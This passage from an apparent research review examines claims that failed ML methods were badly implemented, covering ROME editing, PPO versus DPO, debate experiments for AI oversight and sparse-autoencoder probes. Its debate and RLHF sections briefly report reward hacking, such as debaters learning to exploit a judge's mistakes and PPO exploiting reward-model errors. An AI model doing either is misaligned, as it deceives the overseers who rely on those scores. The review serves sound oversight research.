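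These models read from left to right, so the first token has no earlier words to draw on, and its activations are very different from those of later tokens. When the subject is the first token, putting random text in front of it moves it to a later position. The averaged key then differs greatly from the plain key, and the denominator shrinks.

This explanation also had to account for three newer models, Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, which did not collapse after the same edits. Their software adds a special token at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, all three models collapsed, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

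Their corrected code, C-ROME, makes the same change as r-ROME. They checked for damage using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The unedited GPT-2-XL scored about 69. With the original code, the worst edit raised this to 26,085, but with C-ROME no edit raised it above 71.

However, most of the affected edits now failed. C-ROME's efficacy on them was 5.19 percent in GPT-2-XL, compared with over 90 percent on ordinary edits. This is because the formula guarantees the new value only for the key that it multiplies by W, which was the plain key in the original code and is the averaged key in the corrected version. For most prompts, the two keys are similar enough that either works. But when the subject is the first token, C-ROME stores the new fact under a key that the plain prompt never produces.

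Yang and colleagues then put random text in front of the test prompts as well. Efficacy rose to 100 percent, but generalization reached only 16.88 percent, compared with 41.88 percent for ordinary edits. This is mostly a workaround, since anyone using the edited model would also have to add random text to their prompts.

Gupta and colleagues' averages could easily hide this problem. Yang and colleagues had 77 harmful edits for GPT-2-XL, from a dataset of 21,919 facts. A corrected method could fail on every one of them and lose less than half a percentage point of efficacy overall. (The two teams' generalization scores are not directly comparable, because Yang's are far lower even for ordinary edits.)

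A more recent test matches Yang and colleagues' account, although it might seem to show that the correction failed. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for watching edits take effect inside a model and reports three new examples in GPT-2-XL. Editing the model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica" raised perplexity about fiftyfold. An edit about Sri Lanka, whose name is more than one token, did no such damage, and neither did one about Germany, whose name came in the middle of the prompt.

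But the China edit used the uncorrected ROME in EasyEdit, a popular library of editing methods. When Benz and colleagues switched to r-ROME, perplexity, the denominator and the size of the edit all returned to normal. This confirmed the diagnosis and the fix on another example, although these measurements do not show whether the model learned the new "fact" about China.

In *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat, one of r-ROME's inventors, asked the library's maintainers to include the correction. They agreed, but the library offers r-ROME alongside the original, so the old code was still easy to run by mistake. A researcher who picks "ROME" from the list can reproduce a failure that other researchers explained in 2024.

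### PPO's unlisted ingredients

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. A large update based on a few lucky tries can ruin the model, so TRPO (trust region policy optimization, 2015) limits how much each update can change its behaviour. PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) uses a safeguard called clipping, which needs less computation. Clipping stops pushing an action's probability further once the ratio of its new value to its old one leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping for the improvement.

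Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine techniques in the standard PPO code that the TRPO code lacked. The PPO paper mentioned these techniques only in passing or not at all. Among them were rescaling the rewards, choosing the starting weights differently and lowering the learning rate during training. The researchers then trained both methods on simulated robots, with and without the techniques, and averaged the rewards over at least 80 runs each time.

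| Robot | TRPO | PPO without extras | TRPO with extras | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

PPO wins easily in the original comparison, which is between the first and last columns. Without the extras, PPO is slightly behind on one robot and modestly ahead on the others. With them, TRPO nearly catches up on Hopper and clearly wins on Humanoid, but PPO keeps a real lead on Walker. The Humanoid result needs some caution because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but used PPO's standard ones. Still, most of PPO's original advantage came from details that anyone could have added to TRPO.

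They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best extras to use without it. The reward on Humanoid was 831, about the same as with clipping, but on Walker it fell from 3,292 to 2,867. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two versions as indistinguishable, which is too strong for Walker. The survey cites later work that supports the broader finding, including a study of 250,000 trained agents in which three implementation details accounted for most of the variation in results.

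Implementations of PPO can behave very differently. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on 56 video games in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. Three achieved superhuman scores in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15 percent. The researchers traced the gap mainly to differences in the code. They also repeated an earlier study with another team's implementation of a different algorithm, and two of the study's three conclusions reversed. When a critic tests one implementation of a method and it fails, the result may therefore apply only to that implementation.

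### PPO and DPO in language models

PPO later became a standard tool for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give answers people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, PPO maximizes

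r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The fraction compares the probability of that response under the current model, π, with its probability under a reference copy, usually the model before this training. A larger β penalizes moving away from the reference more strongly.

DPO (direct preference optimization) does not use a separate reward model. The model that maximizes the expression above implies a reward r(x, y) equal to β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO trains the language model directly so that this implied reward is higher for the response people preferred than for the one they rejected. It is simpler to run than PPO, and by 2024 it often did better on academic benchmarks, although OpenAI had used PPO to build ChatGPT.

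Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academic versions of PPO lacked important details. They started with a PPO program that used batches of 64 and added three changes in turn:

- Advantage normalization puts the advantages, which measure how much better each response did than expected, on a common scale.
- A larger batch bases each update on more responses.
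- A moving reference lets the reference copy gradually follow the model during training, so the penalty does not hold the model too close to its starting point.

The test used APPS, a collection of programming problems, and a 34-billion-parameter model. Each score is the percentage of problems that the model solved with at least one of five programs.

| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
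|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batch | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Basic PPO cut the introductory score by more than half, and a researcher who tested only this version would have concluded that PPO damages programming ability. With all three changes, PPO improved the model at every difficulty level, while an iterative version of DPO scored 34.2 percent on the introductory problems, below the starting model. But the benefit depended on model size. In a model with 7 billion weights, the full version of PPO scored 29.4 percent, slightly below the 30.0 percent before PPO.

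The missing details explain PPO's poor reputation less well for dialogue. On a dialogue dataset, basic PPO already scored 0.706 to DPO's 0.611, and the three changes raised PPO's score only to 0.718. Xu and colleagues therefore did not reproduce on that task the failure they wanted to explain. Something else must have held PPO back wherever it lost to DPO in dialogue, perhaps poor reward models or other faults in the code.

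DPO's defenders could also blame the implementation. On CodeContest, a harder programming test, DPO reduced the model's score from 15.2 percent to zero, and its output included many meaningless snippets. That collapse raises questions about the DPO setup, just as basic PPO's results did about PPO. On a safety dataset, Xu and colleagues raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55.4 to 71.8 percent by first training the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset.

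They also made an argument against DPO that does not depend on its code. Suppose a model has three possible responses, and people have compared only the first two and preferred the first. DPO's training goal is fully satisfied once the second response has zero probability, even if the model gives the third 90 percent of the time. PPO's penalty rules this out if the reference model never gives the third response. The example is artificial, but it is a reason to expect trouble from DPO when the preference data cover few of a model's possible responses.

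Later work has not settled whether PPO or DPO is better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, cites a result that the two perform equally well when the reward model and the language model can represent matching sets of preferences. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five training methods on models with 7 and 8 billion weights to see how well training carries over to new kinds of text. PPO mostly did worse than DPO at summarizing the kind of text used in training, but they did not test Xu and colleagues' three changes. They also found that the choice of training data often mattered more than the choice of method.

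### What makes a diagnosis convincing

The ROME diagnosis is about as strong as such diagnoses get. Gupta and colleagues identified the fault precisely enough for anyone to check it in the code. Yang and colleagues worked out which edits would fail and caused the failure in models that had not shown it before. The repair stopped the collapse, and Benz and colleagues confirmed these findings on an edit that neither team had tried.

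The prediction about which cases fail probably deserves the most weight. A repair can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the alleged fault, especially if researchers tried several and reported the best. It is much harder to guess correctly that an edit about China will wreck a model but one about Sri Lanka will not.

The researchers who fixed ROME also had little freedom to choose a fix that made the method look good, because the published derivation already specified a single key. PPO has no comparable standard, so adding advantage normalization or a moving reference may be closer to improving the method than to fixing a mistake, and TRPO with PPO's extras is arguably a new algorithm. The experiments still show that the earlier comparisons were misleading, but they are weaker evidence that the original method worked all along.

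By contrast, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments in language models, dropped the editing method MEND after poor results that it described as "likely due to an implementation error" in a software library. That may well be right, and leaving MEND out was fairer than reporting it as a failure. But the paper doesn't name the error, so nobody can tell whether MEND would have worked.

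### What the repairs leave untouched

Correcting ROME's code did not make it a reliable way to update a model. Gupta and colleagues found that performance on other tasks still declined gradually over thousands of edits, which they regard as an inherent limitation. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that edits in higher layers carry over poorly to rephrased prompts. The original and rephrased prompts produce increasingly different keys in those layers, so the rephrased prompts often fail to retrieve the new value. The corrected code uses one key consistently in the formula, which does not solve this problem.

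The correction also doesn't show that the ROME paper was right about where facts are stored. When Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2-XL where Elon Musk was born, words associated with South Africa first appeared among its ten most likely answers at layer 39. After a ROME edit changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely answer at layer 24. This suggests that the edit inserted an answer by a different route instead of rewriting the original memory.

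They also used Meng and colleagues' tracing method to locate the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the result was layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. These are only a few examples, but they fit a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the best layer to edit has little to do with the layer that tracing identifies.

In RLHF, better PPO code helps a model behave as people want only as far as the reward model captures what they want. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PPO can exploit a reward model's errors, earning high scores for answers that people would not prefer. They left the question of how to train a good reward model to future work. In their programming experiments, they avoided the problem by rewarding programs that passed a set of tests, which is possible only where a computer can check the answer.

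## Repeating the experiment under the conditions defenders asked for

Once someone had pointed out the mismatched vectors in ROME's code, other researchers could confirm the fix. Defenders of a method often can't identify a specific bug like this. They say instead that the critics ran the experiment under the wrong conditions, perhaps with too little training or unsuitable participants. Someone then has to repeat the experiment under the right conditions, and the two sides may not agree on what those are.

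The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem after studying the early search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other laboratories built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't judge whether the detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves to detect, which was the question they had built the detectors to answer. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. If people count a test as competent only when it finds the effect, they can never treat a failed test as evidence against the effect.

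One way to address this dispute is to run a positive control, a test case in which a working method is known to succeed. Weber's critics sent artificial pulses of known strength into their detectors to show that the detectors could have picked up a signal. Weber could still answer that real gravitational waves might look different from the pulses.

Both sides can also agree on the conditions before anyone sees a result. Suppose an idea has a 50 percent chance of being right, and a wrong idea never passes the test. If its defenders agree beforehand that a correct idea would pass 80 percent of the time, a failure lowers the chance that it is right to 0.1/0.6, or 17 percent. If the test is so poor that a correct idea would pass only 20 percent of the time, a failure lowers that chance only to 0.4/0.9, or 44 percent. A defender who hasn't committed to either pass rate can choose the 20 percent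 figure after the idea fails the test.

### Psychologists test the excuse

In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported repeating 100 published studies and confirming only 36 of the 97 that had originally found an effect. For 11 of the studies, the original researchers had objected to the new design before data collection, and the replicators had not fully addressed the objections. Only one of those 11 findings held up. Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2016 that such unresolved objections were a likely reason for the failures.

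In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested that argument on ten of the 11 studies. They found too few laboratories for the last one. Before collecting data, they revised each protocol to meet the original researchers' objections and submitted it to expert reviewers, often the original researchers. One team tested American students in English instead of Italians in Italian. Another rewrote a story about a workplace conflict so that students could identify with it more easily.

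They also reran the old protocols with many more participants than before. This made it possible to tell whether a better result came from the experts' advice or from the larger samples. In total, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites. The table gives effect sizes as r, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect.

| Version of the ten studies | Median participants per study | Median effect (r) |
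|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | 0.37 |
| First replications | 85.5 | 0.11 |
| Old protocols, run again | 562.5 | 0.04 |
| Revised protocols | 629.5 | 0.05 |

On average, the revised protocols raised the effect by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. Even the upper end of the uncertainty range for that increase was about 0.05, far too small to close a gap of more than 0.3.

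Two of the ten revised protocols produced a statistically significant effect, and none of the old ones did. Only one of those two effects was clearly larger than under the old protocol. In that study, the one with the rewritten story, r rose from 0.02 to 0.09, a third of the original 0.27. In the study that moved from Italy to the United States, r fell from 0.05 under the old protocol to −0.16 under the revised one, the opposite direction from the original finding.

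Ebersole and colleagues caution that the project can't show that expert advice is useless for real effects, because if an original finding was a fluke, no protocol could have made it replicate. They also note that the ten studies were not a random sample, and that the replicators had started from the original materials and made a serious effort the first time.

That last point limits the comparison with machine learning, where a critic may start from someone else's faulty library. Details can also matter far more in machine learning. Three additions to PPO turned a severe loss on programming problems into a clear gain, and nothing similar happened in any of the ten psychology studies. Machine-learning researchers can also often rerun exactly the same experiment, which psychologists can never do. We therefore can't use the psychologists' low success rate to estimate how often it is wrong to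 blame the implementation in machine learning.

Experts had raised the objections in *Many Labs 5* before seeing the results, which gave them more weight than most replies that blame implementation. The objections still explained almost none of the failures. There is even less reason to believe an untested objection that someone thought of only after a failure.

### A dispute without agreed conditions

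Google's long argument over chip design shows how hard it is to settle an experiment's conditions afterwards. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* a reinforcement learning system that places the large components of a computer chip, such as blocks of memory. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. The system first trained on other chips, a stage called pre-training, and then on the chip it had to lay out.

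Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a negative assessment of the system in 2023, using Google's public code and rebuilding parts Google had not released. In most of their comparisons, the system did worse than a commercial design tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it.

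Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024, in *That Chip Has Sailed*, that the critics had not tested the published method. They said Cheng's team had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training before it converged. They also objected that the test chips used outdated manufacturing technology.

The critics defended their decision to skip pre-training. They pointed out that Google had not released a pre-trained model when they ran their tests, and that the documentation for its public code described results without one that were comparable to or better than those in the paper. Their choice was reasonable, but they did not test the full method. The *Nature* paper had already described pre-training as part of it, so defenders did not add the requirement in response to the poor results.

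The complaints about computing power and early stopping are easier to check, because someone could run the same code for longer, with more processors, and see whether the layouts keep improving. Simulated annealing would need the same extra time.

Google released a pre-trained model in 2024, which let outsiders try that part of the method. Google says it has used the system to design several generations of its AI chips. This is good evidence that its engineers find the layouts useful, but not that a well-tuned older method would have done worse on the same chips. At the end of 2024 the two sides still disagreed about the results and about what a fair test would be. To settle the matter, they would probably have to agree before running the comparison on which chips to use, the pre-training data, the computing budget for each method and when training stops.

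### Debate fails twice

In research on AI safety via debate, several teams changed the conditions after a failure and published what happened. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors can't answer. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. Developers would train the systems to win. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, debaters who have fully learned the game should do best by telling the truth.

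*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) was an early test with people in every role. It used questions from the QuALITY dataset about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Professional writers who had read the passage argued for one of the answers in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotes as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

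The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the whole story, too little time to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotes, and others also saw the quotes and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68.0 percent with the story alone, 73.3 percent with quotes and 71.7 percent with quotes and arguments. Judges also did best with quotes and no arguments on the other questions.

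Parrish and colleagues considered several explanations. The time limit might have been too short, but in their pilot tests, changing it between 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. Some judges distrusted the arguments because they knew one of each pair was misleading, and in a survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had chosen to ignore the arguments. The explanation most relevant to debate was that the two writers never answered each other. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more than one turn and left this for later research.

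Within months, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran a follow-up, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments, kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and extended the time limit to five minutes. Judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for judges who saw only the story and quotes. When the scoring gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7 and 66.7 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, since two people rated the arguments for quality and gave them an average score above 7 out of 10.

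The researchers had identified a condition missing from their earlier experiment, but when they added it, debate again failed to help. They concluded that debate did not help with reading comprehension, though it might help with something like highly technical questions.

### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), a partly overlapping team, then changed much more of the experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They kept the QuALITY stories but did not let judges read them. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and ask for as many rounds as they wanted, though each round slightly lowered their score.

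The baseline also changed to consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single expert who had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. If the formats were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy several months after it began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that period.

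When GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue well enough, or that they had not worked hard enough on its prompt. They had some independent evidence for this. In AI debates, 35 percent of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3 percent in human debates. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges caught it 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human consultants.

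Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then tested stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They mainly used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The judges again could not see the story, and a tool checked whether each quote was genuine. The 21 human judges had gone through training and selection, and the final test had 47 questions.

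| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language model that could read the whole story scored 92.5 percent, so debate closed more than half of the gap in scores between knowing nothing about the story and having all of it. Khan and colleagues got the predicted result after improving the AI debaters, which supports the reply that AI debaters had not argued well enough.

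They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with skilled people. This trend matters more for the 2018 proposal than any single score because, if AI systems keep getting better at persuasion, a format that benefits from persuasive skill has an advantage.

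### Which change made the difference

These experiments differ in so many ways that the success does not explain the earlier failure by itself.

| Condition | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Debaters' quotes only | Debaters' quotes only |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | Up to the judge, 2.7 on average | 3 |
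| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | Tried both ways |
| Debaters | Paid writers | Paid writers | Mostly student debaters | Language models |
| Compared with | The same quotes without arguments | The same quotes without arguments | One expert, wrong half the time | One expert, wrong half the time, or no help |
| Did debate help? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Michael and colleagues suggested that their result was better because the debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and the judges knew much less than the debaters. Later experiments tested the first two explanations. People judging Khan and colleagues' debates were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions during the debate. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got markedly worse with more rounds.

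*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. It compares one-turn debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments for the two answers. With one turn, the judge sees the same kind of exchange in both formats, but judges were more accurate when the models had trained as debaters. A model that trains against an opponent seems to learn to write more informative arguments, even when its opponent can't reply. This makes it harder to blame the first failure on the lack of rebuttals.

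By elimination, the main reason is probably that the judges couldn't see the story. Hearing two people argue about a text plausibly helps someone who knows nothing about it much more than someone who can skim it. But the case is indirect, because the evidence on extra rounds comes from model judges and none of these experiments changed only the judge's access to the story. A direct test would give half of the human judges in Khan and colleagues' setup a few minutes with the text and compare them with judges who had the same time but no debate.

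The table also shows that the later experiments had a baseline that was easier to beat. The 2022 experiments compared debate with the same quotes shown without the arguments. The human tests of 2023 and 2024 compared it with one unreliable expert or no help at all, and neither showed people both sides' quotes alone. Khan and colleagues ran that comparison with a model judge, and the result agrees with the 2022 experiments. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Free prose apparently made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead the judge.

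The same part of the format may therefore have helped in both the failed experiment and the successful one. In both, two people or models with opposing aims searched a long text for evidence, and the judge benefited from what they found. This search is an important part of debate because a lone expert arguing for the wrong answer has no reason to reveal the passage that refutes it. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant contributed to 52 percent of the mistakes. But the claim that judges benefit from this search is narrower than the claim that they can find the truth by following two sides' reasoning.

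### When there is nothing to quote

An AI system more capable than its supervisor may understand things it can't prove with a quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions as well as reading comprehension. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and most judges were weaker models.

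Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then it did no better than giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 percent, however well the judge could do alone.

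A more realistic version of the experiment had the model defend the answer it would have chosen anyway. A consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, judges were much better at rejecting the model's wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting its correct ones. This is an advantage for training, where a judge who approves a model's mistakes would reinforce them.

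Kenton and colleagues gave two reasons why the results might understate debate's value. Developers train models much more to answer questions directly than to judge debates, so the judges may have lacked practice. Nobody had trained the debaters to debate, either. The first reason suggests trying human judges, and a large experiment has since used them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with no hidden text to quote. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, while consultancy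 made no significant difference.

This is the best evidence here that debate can help people without privileged access to a text. The effect is modest, since the judges started below the 50 percent that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, could easily be due to chance.

Results with model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9. The lack of practice that Kenton and colleagues suspected may be part of the reason, but the judge's ability matters too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. This format beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge, while debate did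 better by about 3 percent with two stronger judges. That is a problem for a method meant to help weak judges supervise strong systems. Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If so, some of the null results on mathematics and logic may come from tests in which the debaters were not much better than the judge at this.

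### What the later results vindicate

The successes of 2023 and 2024 do not overturn the failures of 2022, because the later experiments tested a different condition. The 2022 tests found that people who can skim a story gain nothing measurable from reading arguments about it. The later ones found that people who can't see the story do better with two opposed experts than with one unreliable one, which was worth redesigning the experiment to learn. Defenders of debate were right that the first tests provided little evidence about judges who can't check the source. They would be wrong to say that those tests were simply badly run, because one of the successful experiments again found, with a model judge, that quotes help and arguments add nothing.

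The 2018 proposal was about debaters trained until honesty was their best strategy, but most of these experiments used models that had never trained to debate. Blaming the lack of training is a better reply than most, because the proposal included training years before any of the failures. Researchers have begun to test whether training helps. In the 2024 self-play experiments, judges became more accurate as the debaters trained. Carro and colleagues describe two further studies from 2026. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

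## Detecting concepts with sparse autoencoders: critics who tested the excuses themselves

Several teams spent several years working through the possible reasons for debate's first failure. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested most of the obvious excuses for a failed method within one project, which they described in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had a stake in the method, having put much of its effort into research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs it had trained.

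They looked for a task that would matter even to people with no interest in interpretability, and on which a good SAE should have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means deciding whether a user's prompt asks a language model to help with something harmful.

### The case for a sparse probe

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up spurious correlations, which are clues that go with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If only the harmless examples included questions, the probe could learn to look for question marks. An SAE probe is a linear probe that reads latents instead of raw activations, and researchers often limit it to a few latents. If one latent stood for danger and another for violence, a probe limited to a handful of such latents would be less able to use accidental clues. Smith and colleagues therefore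 thought SAE probes might win an out-of-distribution test, though they didn't expect them to win on familiar data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014 and the out-of-distribution test set had 3,850. The test prompts came from different datasets and included harmful prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful. The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights.

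The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent was much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes classified familiar kinds of prompt almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

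The ordinary probe also served as a positive control, because its score of 0.999 showed that the activations contained the information. That score left SAE probes no room to do better, but they only had to come close, and most did not.

### The repairs

Smith and colleagues could have blamed this result on the SAEs' training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, never on the model's own conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chats. The team tested this excuse and several others.

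| Suspected cause | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The SAEs had never seen real chats | Training on chats, from scratch or by fine-tuning | Closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe |
| Other concepts already occupied all the latents | Resetting some latents at random before fine-tuning | No significant further gain |
| The SAEs had seen too few prompts of this kind | Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data | No significant further gain |
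| The probe used the wrong latents | Choosing latents by two different methods | Similar scores |
| The probe looked at the wrong token | Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt | Small gain over one well-chosen token |

The first excuse was partly right, since chat data improved the SAEs considerably but did not close the whole gap. Testing only the original SAEs would have understated how well the method works, and without a test of the objection, critics could have claimed that chat data would close the gap entirely. The results for the other repairs are weaker evidence, because Smith and colleagues suspected that their setup was too noisy to reveal small differences between versions of fine-tuning.

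They also measured how much information the SAEs lost by comparing ordinary probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions with probes trained on the activations themselves. With the original SAEs, the probes on reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower out of distribution, so the SAEs were discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats reduced the out-of-distribution gap by only about a fifth, to 0.039.

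### Four explanations left open

Smith and colleagues ended up with four possible explanations, and guessed that a mixture of them was responsible.

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. Even a perfect SAE would then give a poor sparse probe, so this explanation blames the idea. A milder version is that "harmful" is a fuzzy category that depends on who labels the data, but in that case it is odd that ordinary probes generalized so well.
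- The combination may be simple, but the SAEs may have learned the concepts in a distorted form. This blames the training.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAEs' dictionaries. This also blames the training, and the reconstruction losses support it.
- The SAEs may represent misleading clues just as cleanly as real ones, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones. This blames the idea that sparsity protects a probe from accidents, and better SAE training would not help.

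Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the problem was in the idea being tested, which he saw as a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs. In a public exchange, he said the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few concepts that make sense to humans, and he saw no strong reason to have expected this. He argued that even a flawless SAE might not produce probes that generalize better. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, answered that SAEs ought to help with tasks people care about. He would have accepted a score slightly below the ordinary probe's, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

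Newer evidence supports blaming the training. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, built artificial activations from concepts they chose, so they knew the correct dictionary. A standard algorithm using this dictionary classified new combinations of concepts with about 97 percent accuracy. The SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions, and replacing their encoders with the standard algorithm did not help.

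Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared SAEs with an older dictionary-learning method, which works out the active concepts afresh for each input, on eight text-classification tasks with a smaller Gemma model. Probes on the older method's output averaged 95.79 percent, compared with 94.63 for the SAE and 95.62 for raw activations. The better dictionary closed the SAE's gap but beat the probe on raw activations by only 0.17 points, and these were not out-of-distribution tests. The artificial data also can't show whether harmful intent is a simple concept, because its labels were designed to depend on a single concept.

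### A test on 113 datasets

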